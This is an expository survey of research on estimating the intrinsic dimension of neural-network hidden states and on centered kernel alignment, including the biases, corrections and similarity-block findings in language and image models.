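The other objection concerns last-token clouds. The theorem compares a cloud with its image under a function, so each point at one layer has to determine the corresponding point at the next. A last-token state does not fully determine the last-token state at the next layer, which also depends on the states of earlier tokens. Schulte and Rügamer point out this dependence themselves when they explain why researchers favour the last token.

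The theorem holds for the state of the whole sequence, but the dimension of one part of that state can rise as information arrives from the other parts. Suppose every text has two tokens, where the state of the first is a number anywhere between 0 and 1 and the state of the second is always 0. The last-token cloud is a single point, with dimension 0. If a layer adds the first state to the second, the last-token cloud fills the interval from 0 to 1, and its dimension becomes 1. The layer maps the pair (a, b) to (a, a + b), which is a Lipschitz map, and the cloud of pairs is one-dimensional both before and after.

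For example, Schulte and Rügamer measured the class token in vision transformers, an extra token whose final vector the network uses to classify the image. In a standard vision transformer, this token starts with the same vector for every image, so its cloud begins as a single point and its dimension can only increase from its starting value of zero. Averages over tokens have a similar problem, because two texts with the same average vector at one layer can have different averages at the next.

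If a language model's hidden states are treated as continuous, the last-token dimension is free to rise, so the contradiction between theorem and data is weakest for these models. One could instead say that the dimension for text is zero at every layer and therefore cannot rise in any cloud. But the true profile would then be the same in every language model, trained or untrained, and nobody could learn anything from estimating it.

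The argument is much stronger for AlexNet and VGG. These classifiers have no residual connections, so each layer receives only the complete output of the previous layer, and researchers measured those complete outputs. Only the objection about finite distances applies to them. Schulte and Rügamer suggest, as a minimum test for any future estimator, that its values should not rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. The test is valid for clouds of complete states, but an estimator could fail it on last-token vectors and still be correct.

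### What changes when the estimate rises

The hump appears in too many networks to be an accident, and Schulte and Rügamer looked for its cause in the distances between neighbouring points. In their three language models, the distances to the 1st through 64th neighbours all grow with depth. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards 1. For example, if every point had its nearest neighbour at a distance of 10 and its second-nearest at 11, the TwoNN formula would give 1/log(1.1), or about 10.5. If both distances grow by 10, the ratio falls from 1.1 to 1.05 and the estimate rises to 20.5. In later layers, the distances to farther neighbours grow slightly faster than those to near ones, and the estimate falls a little.

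Schulte and Rügamer then considered what might push the points apart. The ambient dimension can't be the cause in these language models, because it is 4,096 throughout. In a separate test, they placed points from a 50-dimensional ball in increasingly large ambient spaces, and the TwoNN and MLE estimates hardly changed. They also dismissed the angles between vectors as a cause, because the average cosine similarity between the last-token states of different texts changes little across depth. It stays near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia.

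The length of the vectors fits the neighbour distances better, growing from layer to layer with a very similar profile. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the model moves last-token states into different regions of the space as it adds the context that distinguishes one text from another.

However, longer vectors alone cannot explain the rise in estimated ID. Multiplying every vector by the same factor multiplies every distance by that factor, so the ratios between distances stay the same. If the vectors double in length, for example, neighbours at distances of 10 and 11 move to 20 and 22, the ratio is still 1.1, and the estimate is still 10.5. For a ratio to shrink, the distance to the nearer neighbour has to grow by a larger percentage than the distance to the farther one, so the shape of the cloud has to change as well as its size.

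The flat average cosine does not rule out such a change. A cloud of 10,000 points contains about 50 million pairs, and at most 10,000 of them consist of a point and its nearest neighbour. The angles within those pairs could grow without visibly changing the average.

Convolutional networks provide further evidence that vector length is not the general cause. Their vectors tend to get shorter with depth, which Schulte and Rügamer expect because the layers mostly get narrower, but the estimated ID still rises in the early layers. In both these networks and the language models, near and far distances change by similar amounts.

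### The match with spectral entropy

Like the distance ratios, spectral entropy does not change under uniform scaling, because it depends only on each principal component's share of the variance. Schulte and Rügamer computed it at every layer after subtracting the mean vector. In all three language models, it closely resembled the estimated ID across layers, rising steeply at first and falling later. They found a similar match in vision transformers and convolutional networks, and believe they are the first to report it.

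Stretching the ribbon raises both the estimated ID and the spectral entropy without changing the true dimension. Before the stretch, the variance across the ribbon is a millionth of the variance along it, so the effective number of components, e^H, is almost exactly 1. Afterwards the two variances are equal and e^H is 2. The estimated ID also rises from about 1 to about 2. No theorem prevents a Lipschitz map from raising spectral entropy, so a rise in entropy does not create the contradiction that a rise in ID does. Schulte and Rügamer propose that the estimated ID profile is best understood as a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions at each depth.

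Like the objection about finite distances, this proposal takes a rise in the estimate to mean that narrow directions have become wide. The two differ in scale, since an ID estimator uses only each point's neighbourhood, whereas spectral entropy depends on the whole cloud.

The two measures can disagree, as they do for a twisted ring with an ID of 1 and an effective number of components of 10. Their agreement in real networks is therefore an empirical finding that still needs an explanation, and it is not universal. Ansuini and colleagues reported that principal component analysis did not reveal the hunchback in much the same image classifiers, possibly because they summarized the variances differently. In some language-model measurements, spectral entropy is low in the middle layers. Schulte and Rügamer base their case on the similarity of the plotted curves. A stricter test would change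 the spread of variance while leaving neighbour distances alone, or the reverse.

### Repeated words and the scale of the neighbourhood

The estimate also depends on which points go into the cloud. Osman and colleagues compared texts that end in a noun with texts that end in a preposition, using 10,000 last-token vectors from Qwen3-8B for each. Nouns had the higher ID at nearly every layer, but the noun texts ended in more than 2,600 different words and the preposition texts in only about 43. With 25 words of each kind and 400 texts per word, prepositions had the higher ID. The first result therefore doesn't show that nouns have a richer range of meanings.

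To find out why, they varied the number of different words. They took passages of four Wikipedia sentences, cut each one off at a noun in the fourth sentence, and assembled eleven clouds of 10,000 passages each. The number of different nouns in a cloud ranged from one, used 10,000 times, to 10,000, used once each. The preceding text was different in every passage.

Vectors for the same word in different contexts usually lie closer to each other than to vectors for other words, so each word forms a small cluster. With N passages and n different words, a cluster contains m = N/n points, and each point has m − 1 neighbours that share its word. Osman and colleagues run GRIDE on each point's (k/2)th and kth nearest neighbours. If k is smaller than m, both neighbours can come from the same cluster, and the estimate reflects how one word's vector varies with context. They call this the local regime.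 If k/2 is at least m, both neighbours must belong to other words, and the estimate reflects how the words are arranged, which is the global regime. Between these two regimes, the nearer neighbour can share the word but the farther one cannot.

The transition begins at k = m, which is the same as

n = N/k.

For 10,000 passages and k = 128, this is about 78 words. The formula also gives the minimum share of the 128 neighbours that end in a different word.

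| Different nouns | Passages per noun | Least share of neighbours with another noun | Regime at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | 0% | Local |
| 50 | 200 | 0% | Local |
| 100 | 100 | 23% | In transition |
| 250 | 40 | 70% | Global |
| 1,000 | 10 | 93% | Global |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100% | Global |

The measurements matched the formula at all six scales, from k = 16 to k = 512, with nothing fitted to the data. They also matched when Osman and colleagues replaced GRIDE with the MLE, mixed several parts of speech, or used seven other models with up to 12 billion parameters.

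In the global regime, the estimates increase with the number of nouns until they level off. In the local regime, they are lower overall and decrease as the number of nouns grows. Osman and colleagues conjecture that a larger cluster contains more of the ways context can change a word. An edge effect would produce the same local trend, because estimates fall when neighbourhoods approach the size of the whole cloud, and with 200 passages per noun, a neighbourhood of 128 points covers most of the cluster.

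This explains the problem with the first comparison of nouns and prepositions. It had an average of about 4 passages per noun and 230 per preposition, so the noun estimate was global and the preposition estimate largely local. The matched comparison used 400 passages per word, so both estimates were local. It indicates that a single preposition's vector varies in more ways across contexts than a single noun's, but it provides little evidence about how the two classes compare as a whole. English has too few prepositions for a matched global comparison at this scale.

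The clusters also weaken with depth. Osman and colleagues measured the fraction of a point's m − 1 nearest neighbours that share its word. In the early and middle layers, almost all do. By the final layers, the fraction drops to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the clouds with the most varied vocabulary, which is still far above chance.

This change can create a peak in the estimate that is unrelated to dimension. Suppose a cloud is in transition, with the 64th neighbour inside the word's cluster at a distance of 1 and the 128th in another cluster at a distance of 3. The median ratio of the two distances is 2^(1/d), so a ratio of 3 gives an estimated dimension of about 0.6. If the clusters spread out in a later layer and the ratio drops to 1.05, the estimate rises to about 14. Osman and colleagues found a sharp second peak in the late layers, but only in the clouds at the transition, and they attribute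 it to the change of regime.

Second peaks in earlier studies might have a similar origin. If one text in twenty ends in "the", a cloud of 10,000 points contains 500 such texts, alongside many whose final word occurs only once. An ordinary corpus therefore mixes both regimes, in proportions that depend on k. Cheng and colleagues, who used large neighbourhoods, found a second peak in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, whereas Baroni and colleagues, who used TwoNN, did not. This difference is consistent with the explanation, but it cannot be the full explanation, because Baroni and colleagues found second peaks in three other models.

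The main peak in the middle of the network appeared in all of these variations, whether or not the neighbours shared a word, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of vocabulary. Osman and colleagues take it to be a real property of how the representations change with depth. The peak's persistence does not answer Schulte and Rügamer, who object to calling this property a dimension and whose result Osman and colleagues cite without disputing.

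### Point clouds from a single text

Some well-known findings reverse when all the points come from one text. Viswanathan and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of each text's 1,024 tokens separately, using GRIDE with the second and fourth nearest neighbours. The average profile for Llama-3-8B still peaks in the early to middle layers. But the estimates are around 10, compared with around 40 for last tokens taken from many texts, and shuffling the tokens raises the peak instead of lowering it.

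They cut a text into 4 blocks of 256 tokens and shuffled the blocks, then repeated this with 16 blocks of 64, and so on down to single tokens. The more finely they cut the text, the higher the peak in estimated dimension became. The results were much the same for Mistral and Pythia, and with two other estimators based on nearest neighbours.

Viswanathan and colleagues explain the reversal by what the points have in common. The tokens of a coherent passage share a topic and constrain one another, so their vectors are related and vary in few independent directions. Shuffling breaks these relations. Last tokens from unrelated texts have little in common, and they differ mostly in the content of their texts, which shuffling destroys. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither supports the general claim that meaningful text has a higher or lower ID.

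In a second experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues kept the word order but replaced between 10% and 100% of the words in Wikitext passages with unrelated ones. The average ID was clearly higher with only 10% of the words replaced, and most of the increase occurred by about 40% to 60%. The differences were largest around layers 3 to 9 and 19 to 29.

In Llama, Mistral, Pythia and OPT, the single-text ID was also higher for texts with higher surprisal, meaning those that were harder for the model to predict. This correlation was already present in the early layers. Cheng and colleagues had found a weak tendency in the opposite direction, but they compared models and corpora rather than texts within one model.

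Viswanathan and colleagues trace the link to the last step of the network, which turns a vector into a score for each token and then into probabilities. They illustrate it with a simplified case. Suppose a model has D candidate tokens and its probabilities are equally likely to be any set of D numbers that add up to 1. The average entropy of the prediction is then

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D,

which is 1.93 for 10 candidates and 4.19 for 100. More room for the predictions to vary means more uncertainty on average. In Llama, the logarithm of the ID of the token scores had a correlation of 0.6 with the average entropy. The argument applies directly only to the final layer. For earlier layers, Viswanathan and colleagues rely on the observation that texts with a high ID at one layer tend to have a high ID at the last one too.

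They also checked whether the constant-density assumption holds. In Llama, the density around a typical token was roughly constant out to about the 20th neighbour, well beyond the fourth. For one text, they confirmed that the TwoNN ratios follow the expected straight line at every layer. The same plot for the second and fourth neighbours was curved, as it should be even at perfectly constant density, because the ratio follows a Pareto law only for consecutive neighbours, such as the first and second. They took the curve as a sign that a better test is needed.

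An estimate can be useful without equaling the dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the estimated ID at each layer of Llama to recognize malicious prompts, such as attempts to get around a model's safety training. On three datasets of prompts with 500 to 1,000 tokens, the classifier reached 90% to 94% accuracy. Llama Guard, a dedicated safety model, reached 53% to 80% on the same datasets. On one dataset, the classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to between 59% and 68% for prompts of 100 to 500 tokens. In another, the harmless prompts came from a different collection than the malicious ones, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell the collections apart.

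### Reasoning traces

Points can also come from text the model generates. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 school-level maths problems from the GSM8K collection and recorded the hidden state for each new token, up to 30 per answer, which gives at most 1,500 points per layer. They estimated the ID using the MLE with 20 neighbours. In Qwen3-8B, their main model, the estimate fell in the middle layers, where most other studies find a peak.

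They report the same pattern in four more models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Schulte and Rügamer saw the estimate rise through that model's early layers when each point came from a different text, so the choice of model alone does not explain the contrast.

The make-up of the cloud is a likely reason. Each answer contributes up to 30 consecutive states that share nearly all of their context, and the estimator uses 20 neighbours. All 20 could come from the same answer, just as a noun's neighbours in the local regime can all be instances of the same word. If early layers group the states by token and middle layers group them by problem, the neighbours, and therefore the estimate, would change with depth. Zhang and colleagues do not report which points are neighbours at each layer, so this explanation remains to be tested. Thirty tokens also cover only the opening of many answers.

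Zhang and colleagues interpret the dip as a sign that the middle layers turn information about particular tokens into compact, abstract rules. As support, they trained classifiers to recognize patterns such as ABBA in "cat dog dog cat" and tested them on sequences made from entirely different words. The classifiers worked best in a similar range of layers to the dip. But they used short artificial sequences, while the ID estimates came from maths answers, so the two results describe different sets of representations. Cheng and colleagues had also placed abstraction in the middle of the network, but they associated it with a high ID.

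## Centered kernel alignment and what makes two layers score as similar

An ID estimate describes one layer at a time, so two layers can have the same estimated ID and still arrange their inputs in different ways. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the arrangements directly. Both layers must process the same inputs, but they can have different ambient dimensions and belong to different networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) took the index from earlier work on kernel methods and proposed it for neural networks.

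### From two layers to one score

Suppose researchers pass n inputs through a network and record each input's vector at two layers. They then center each layer's vectors by subtracting their mean. Otherwise, an offset shared by all the inputs could dominate the comparison.

CKA then takes the dot product of every pair of vectors at the same layer, by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The dot products fill an n × n table, K for the first layer and L for the second. The size of the table depends only on the number of inputs, so layers with different ambient dimensions can be compared.

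The last step measures how well the two tables agree:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / ( √ΣKᵢⱼ² · √ΣLᵢⱼ² )

The numerator is large when pairs of inputs with large products at one layer also have large products at the other. Up to a constant factor, it is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). If each table is treated as one long vector, the denominator cancels the effect of the vectors' lengths, so the result is the cosine of the angle between them.

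For example, suppose each layer has a single coordinate and there are three inputs. After centering, the inputs are at −1, 0 and 1 in the first layer, and at −1, −1 and 2 in the second. The sum of the products KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ is 9, and the square roots of the sums of Kᵢⱼ² and Lᵢⱼ² are 2 and 6, so CKA is 9/(2 × 6) = 0.75. For layers with one coordinate, CKA always equals the squared correlation between the two lists of positions.

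If the matrices X and Y hold the centered vectors as rows, the same score is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ ),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This linear form is cheaper when there are more inputs than coordinates. It also shows why the score cannot be negative, since the numerator is a sum of squares.

The dot product is one choice of kernel, or similarity function. Another is the radial basis function (RBF), which falls from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart, at a rate set by a bandwidth. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most experiments, and almost all later work uses the dot product, also called the linear kernel.

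### What the score ignores

CKA stays the same when a layer's point cloud is rotated or reflected, or when its coordinates are reordered, because these changes leave every dot product unchanged. It also stays the same when all the vectors are multiplied by the same number, because this scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor. It does change when a layer stretches some directions more than others.

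Older indices are also unaffected by such stretching. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the coordinates at each layer so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) drops the smallest principal components of each layer before applying CCA.

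CCA is unaffected by any invertible linear change of coordinates. The rationale is that the next layer could undo such a change by adjusting its weights. However, CCA finds a perfect match between any two layers that each have as many independent coordinates as there are inputs, because some weighted sum of those coordinates matches any pattern across the inputs. Kornblith and colleagues proved that every index with this invariance has the same problem. They also argued that how far a layer's activations stretch in each direction carries information, because networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components.

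The main test used ten convolutional networks with the same design but different starting weights. For each layer of one network, the test checked whether the most similar layer of another network was the one in the same position. Random guessing would be right about one time in ten.

| Index | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA, two versions | 9.9% and 15.1% |
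| CCA, two versions | 1.4% and 10.6% |

The contrast was much weaker for transformers, where all the indices passed the test. Passing shows that an index can be used to match the same layer across two networks, but not how much two layers must differ before the score drops.

### How variance weights the comparison

Kornblith and colleagues also rewrote linear CKA in terms of principal components. Let λᵢ be the variance along component i of the first layer, and let uᵢ be the list of the inputs' positions along that component, scaled to length 1. Let λ′ⱼ and u′ⱼ be the same quantities for the second layer. Then

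CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ λ′ⱼ (uᵢ · u′ⱼ)² / ( √Σλᵢ² · √Σλ′ⱼ² ).

The factor (uᵢ · u′ⱼ)² is the squared correlation between the inputs' positions along the two components. It is 1 if both components spread the inputs out in the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are uncorrelated. CKA weights each pair of components by the product of their variances.

Suppose each of two layers has one component of variance 100 and 99 components of variance 1. The two large components match perfectly, and all the other components are unrelated across layers. The numerator of CKA is 100 × 100 = 10,000. Each square root in the denominator is √(10,000 + 99), so CKA is 10,000/10,099, or about 0.99, even though the shared component holds just over half of each layer's variance (100 of 199). Removing that component from both layers reduces CKA to 0.

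Now suppose that the layers share the 99 small components and their large components are unrelated. They again have about half of their variance in common, but CKA is 99/10,099, or about 0.01. CCA ranks the two cases the other way round. Its average squared correlation is 0.01 when only the large component matches and 0.99 when only the small ones do. Neither index is wrong, but CKA gives more weight to components with more variance, while CCA weights all components equally.

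A component can have a large effect on CKA with much less than half the variance. If the large component in the first example has a variance of 10 instead of 100, it accounts for about 9% of the total, and CKA is still 0.50.

Small components can affect what a network does. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers removed principal components from a network's representations. CKA between the original and reduced representations was still high after accuracy had fallen by more than 15 percent. Another index, orthogonal Procrustes, rotates one representation to fit the other as well as possible and measures the remaining distance. It followed changes in the network's behaviour more closely than CKA did. The survey also describes an experiment in which researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers. There, CKA and Procrustes both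 followed changes in behaviour better than CCA did.

### Moving part of the cloud

A few points far from the rest can create a large component by themselves. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how strongly this affects the score. They compared a point cloud with a copy in which some of the points had moved a distance c in one direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the cloud and its copy approaches

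[ρ/(1 − ρ)] · [‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²] · √PR.

Here ρ is the fraction of points that stay in place, m is their mean, x is a point of the original cloud and PR is that cloud's participation ratio. Davari and colleagues prove the result for any split of the cloud, so it also covers a single outlier. If one typical point in 10,000 moves away and the participation ratio is 100, CKA approaches about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 points have not moved.

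The decomposition shows that this happens because the move gives the copy a dominant direction separating the points that moved from those that stayed, and the original cloud has no large component with that pattern. If both layers had the same outliers, they would instead push the score towards 1. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) reports such outliers in trained image classifiers.

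Davari and colleagues tested the effect on artificial and real representations. For the artificial case, they drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. The points within each cube kept their relative positions, but linear CKA between the original and shifted data soon fell below 0.2. CKA with a wide-bandwidth RBF kernel behaved similarly. Only a very narrow bandwidth, which makes the kernel sensitive to close neighbours alone, left the score unchanged.

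They then took the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and moved all the images of one class further from the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to 0, while a single linear classifier labelled more than 90% of the images correctly both before and after the move.

In another experiment, they retrained a network to bring its similarity map close to one they had drawn while keeping its outputs. Accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% after they made all the layers similar, and 85.4% after they made them all dissimilar. They also produced maps that looked like a Christmas tree and a carrot. Wide ResNets ended up with nearly the same map as a narrow one, and their accuracy changed by about half a percentage point.

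In the network whose layers they had made similar, Davari and colleagues found that part of one class had moved far from the other images, much as in their theorem. The training objective did not specify this shift. The experiments prove that networks with nearly the same outputs can have very different CKA maps, but they do not show that ordinary training often has this effect. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter the problematic changes, and they are most concerned about models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled.

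### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Networks can also score as similar when they have little in common except their inputs. Davari and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 classifier with an untrained network and with one trained on random labels. In both comparisons, early layers had fairly high CKA even though their filters looked very different.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, attribute such scores to the inputs. In the first few layers of any network, two nearly identical photographs tend to have more similar vectors than two very different photographs do. The tables K and L therefore both resemble the table of similarities between the raw images, which makes them resemble each other.

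In one demonstration, the first layers of two ResNets had a CKA of 0.99 after both networks were scrambled by adding random noise to every weight. CKA was only 0.95 between a ResNet trained on ImageNet and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, although these two should have much more in common.

Their correction computes the table K₀ for the raw inputs and subtracts the part of K that K₀ predicts:

K − αK₀, with α chosen by least squares.

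They do the same for L, remove any negative eigenvalues so that the results are valid kernels, and compute CKA as usual. The score fell to 0.43 for the scrambled networks and to 0.72 for the trained pair, which restored the expected order.

A larger test used 50 pairs of random networks and 50 pairs in which one network was trained on ImageNet and the other on CIFAR-10. At each of eight depths, Cui and colleagues counted how many trained pairs scored clearly above the random ones. The correction raised the average share of such pairs from 24% to 50%. At the third and fourth depths, corrected CKA separated all the trained pairs from the random ones, while ordinary CKA separated none. Beyond the fourth depth, neither version separated any, perhaps because the two datasets contain different classes.

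Whether to apply the correction depends on the research question. Similarity that two separate networks inherit from the inputs is little evidence of what each has learned. When comparing two layers of one network, however, a researcher may want to detect this similarity, since a layer that does not change how the inputs are arranged is in fact similar to the layer before it.

### Too few inputs

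Cui and colleagues used only 20 images in their demonstration, while a convolutional layer has thousands of coordinates. This could have contributed to the score of 0.99, because ordinary CKA is biased upwards when there are few inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula for the score to expect from unrelated random data. With n inputs and P coordinates at both layers, it simplifies to

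P / (P + n + 1).

| Inputs | Expected CKA for unrelated data with 4,096 coordinates |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

These values apply when all coordinates vary independently and equally. For hidden states, the participation ratio is a better guide to the expected score than the number of coordinates. If the participation ratio is 100, the expected score with 1,000 inputs is only about 0.09.

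The bias comes from the diagonals of K and L, which contain the product of each vector with itself. These products are always positive, so the diagonals agree even when the layers are unrelated. The participation ratio is biased for the same reason, and Chun and colleagues remove that bias in a similar way.

The usual correction replaces the diagonals with zeros and adjusts the rest of the calculation. Let K̃ and L̃ be the tables with zero diagonals, let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of their rows, and let S and T be the sums of all their entries. The unbiased estimate of HSIC is

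HSIC = [ Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + S·T/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2/(n − 2)) Σ kᵢlᵢ ] / ( n(n − 3) ).

The second and third terms do the centering. CKA computed from this estimate is called debiased CKA, and it can range from −1 to 1.

Murphy and colleagues tested ordinary and debiased CKA by comparing the layers of two image classifiers with people's fMRI responses to the same 720 photographs. Shuffling the responses, so that each photograph was paired with the response to a different one, hardly lowered ordinary CKA. Debiased CKA was close to zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly matched data, mainly in early visual areas. The researchers recommend comparing every score with shuffled and random controls.

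The unbiased estimate also solves a memory problem. Computing CKA for every pair of layers in a large network would normally require storing all the representations of all the inputs. Nguyen and colleagues instead process small batches of inputs, average the HSIC estimates over the batches and combine the averages only at the end:

CKA = average HSIC(K, L) / √( average HSIC(K, K) · average HSIC(L, L) )

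They used batches of 256 and went through the test images ten times. Such small batches would inflate the score with ordinary HSIC, but the unbiased estimate gives a result that approaches the value for the whole dataset whatever the batch size.

CKA scores still vary with the random sample of images after the bias is removed. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) recomputed scores for 500 random subsets of images. Linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images per subset, but CKA with a narrow-bandwidth RBF kernel still varied slightly more with 30,000.

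Some recent comparisons of language models use few inputs, which makes their CKA scores hard to interpret. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 using 24 pairs of related or synonymous concepts. CKA was about 0.014 for the trained models but above 0.8 for untrained versions. The overlap between nearest neighbours was instead higher for the trained models, at 0.18 to 0.30, than for the untrained ones, at 0.05 to 0.06. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the trained models' low CKA to a few coordinates with very large values. With so few inputs, CKA's bias could account for much of the untrained models' high score.

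### Low scores for the same features

CKA can also give a low score to two layers that share the same information. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives an upper bound on the score when two representations are identical except that one also contains strong, irrelevant noise spread over many coordinates. If the original representation spans k dimensions and there are n inputs, the score is at most √(k/n). For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1, although the noisy layer still contains everything in the other.

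Superposition is a less obvious cause of low similarity scores. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more features than they have coordinates by giving each feature its own direction. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap, and two networks may overlap the same features differently. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) showed that these differences lower scores based on linear regression or on matching individual neurons. For example, a neuron that mixes three features equally has a correlation of only 0.58 with a neuron that responds to one of them.

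CKA does not match individual neurons, but Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, found that superposition affects it too. They treat a representation as y = Az, where z lists n features and A compresses them into m coordinates. If the features are uncorrelated and equally strong, linear CKA between two networks depends only on the matrices AᵀA, which describe how the feature directions overlap. For two independent random choices of A, the score is approximately

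m / (m + n).

Two networks that each compress the same 10,000 features into 1,000 coordinates would therefore score about 0.09. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that a pair of networks that shared only some features could score higher than a pair that shared all of them, if the second pair compressed its features more.

A sparse autoencoder can often still recover the features if only a few are active at a time. It rewrites each vector as a combination of a few entries from a long list of candidate features. Similarity was higher between the recovered features than between the original vectors, both in the simulations and in pretrained vision and language models. The simulations are the stronger evidence because Liu and colleagues knew the true features in them.

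Liu and colleagues acknowledge that independent random matrices are a worst case. Such matrices are an especially poor model of two layers in one transformer, because the residual stream carries vectors forward in the same coordinates. Superposition is therefore a more serious problem for comparing networks than for interpreting the similarity map of a single network.

Even a genuinely low CKA score is weak evidence that two networks behave differently. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can be arbitrarily close to zero for two networks that compute the same function. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that language models trained to have low CKA with one another still produced very similar outputs. It concludes that researchers have to compare outputs directly to measure a difference in function.

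### Reading a high score

When there are enough inputs, a high score means that the largest components of the two layers arrange those inputs in almost the same way, though this may not hold for other inputs. *Contravariance Theory* also proves that a high linear CKA implies high similarity on two other measures, one based on rotating and rescaling a cloud, the other on a form of linear regression. But the score may have to be extremely close to 1 for this guarantee to be useful. In the worked example, CKA is 0.99, yet ordinary linear regression from one layer to the other explains only half of the variance.

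Distant layers can have a low score even when all neighbouring layers have high scores. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and the angles between successive layers can add up. If layers A and B score 0.9, and so do B and C, the score for A and C can be as low as 0.62. A run of layers therefore counts as a block only if all its pairs have high scores, including the first and last layers.

CKA is symmetric, unlike information imbalance, so it cannot show whether one layer contains all the information in the other plus more. CKA would also stay near 1 if the layers in between changed the components that determine the network's answer, as long as those components had little variance, so a high score does not show that those layers do nothing.

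## Blocks of similar layers and the size of the network relative to its data

Nguyen and colleagues found blocks of similar layers in 2020, when they compared image classifiers of different sizes. The blocks appeared in the larger networks, and further experiments suggested that whether they appear depends on the network's size relative to its training data.

### Width, depth and the first blocks

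Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The layers of these networks form three groups, each with a different image resolution. To make a network deeper, they added layers to every group, increasing the total from 32 to as many as 164. To make it wider, they multiplied the number of channels (the filtered versions of the image that each layer computes) by up to 10. They trained each configuration from 10 random starting points and computed CKA on the test images.

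In the similarity maps of Nguyen and colleagues, brighter cells mean higher scores, and the maps of the smaller networks look like checkerboards. In a ResNet, each residual unit (a small group of layers with one residual addition) produces some representations inside the unit and one after the addition. The representations after additions resemble each other more than they resemble those inside the units, so the scores along a row of the map alternate between high and low. The pattern is visible because the maps include every intermediate result.

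As the networks get deeper or wider, a large, bright square block appears over the checkerboard, mostly in the last two resolution groups. The block appears in ResNet-164 but not in ResNet-38 at its base width. ResNet-164 has more than four times as many layers, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only slightly higher (94.4% versus 93.8%).

Residual connections make neighbouring layers similar, so they could have caused the blocks. To check this, Nguyen and colleagues trained the networks without them. Blocks still appeared as the networks got wider. The researchers could not repeat the test for depth, because very deep networks learn the task poorly without residual connections.

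### Shrinking the training set

Widening a network increases both its absolute size and its size relative to the training set. To separate the two, Nguyen and colleagues kept each architecture fixed and trained it on smaller and smaller subsets of the data, with every class equally represented. They always computed CKA on the full test set, so every map compared layers on the same images.

On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, narrower and shallower networks that had no blocks when trained on the full set developed them when trained on less data. Each network had the same number of parameters in both cases, so absolute size cannot explain the change.

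Whether a network is "large relative to the data" depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the number of training images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images, so a given network has practically the same number of parameters per image on each. But on CIFAR-100 blocks appeared only at greater depths, and Nguyen and colleagues had to add networks with 218 and 224 layers. Telling 100 classes apart is harder than telling 10 apart and probably takes up more of the network.

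Shrinking the training set raises the ratio of parameters to images, but it also makes the data less varied and, with a fixed number of passes through the data, gives the network fewer weight updates. Either of these other changes could contribute to the blocks.

### Variation between training runs

Nguyen and colleagues show maps from five training runs of a deep network and five of a wide one. All ten contain a block, though its size and position vary.

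For ResNet-38, the CKA map comparing networks from two runs looks much like the map of a single run, so layers in the same position match. For the deep and wide networks, layers outside the blocks are still somewhat similar across runs, but layers inside them are highly dissimilar. A wide and a deep network without blocks also match at the same relative depth, so a layer a third of the way through one resembles a layer a third of the way through the other. Layers inside a block have no such counterpart in a network of the other architecture.

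This makes it harder to interpret a block as a processing stage. If the task required what a block computes, different runs would probably learn similar representations there. The evidence is not conclusive, because networks can compute the same function and still have a low CKA. CKA inside a block also mostly reflects the first principal component, which could differ between runs even if the rest of the representation agrees.

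In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues found blocks in networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a dataset of medical images of tissue. The blocks formed early in training, but the representations inside them kept changing substantially. The researchers could remove the blocks by modifying the training, without making the networks less accurate on new images.

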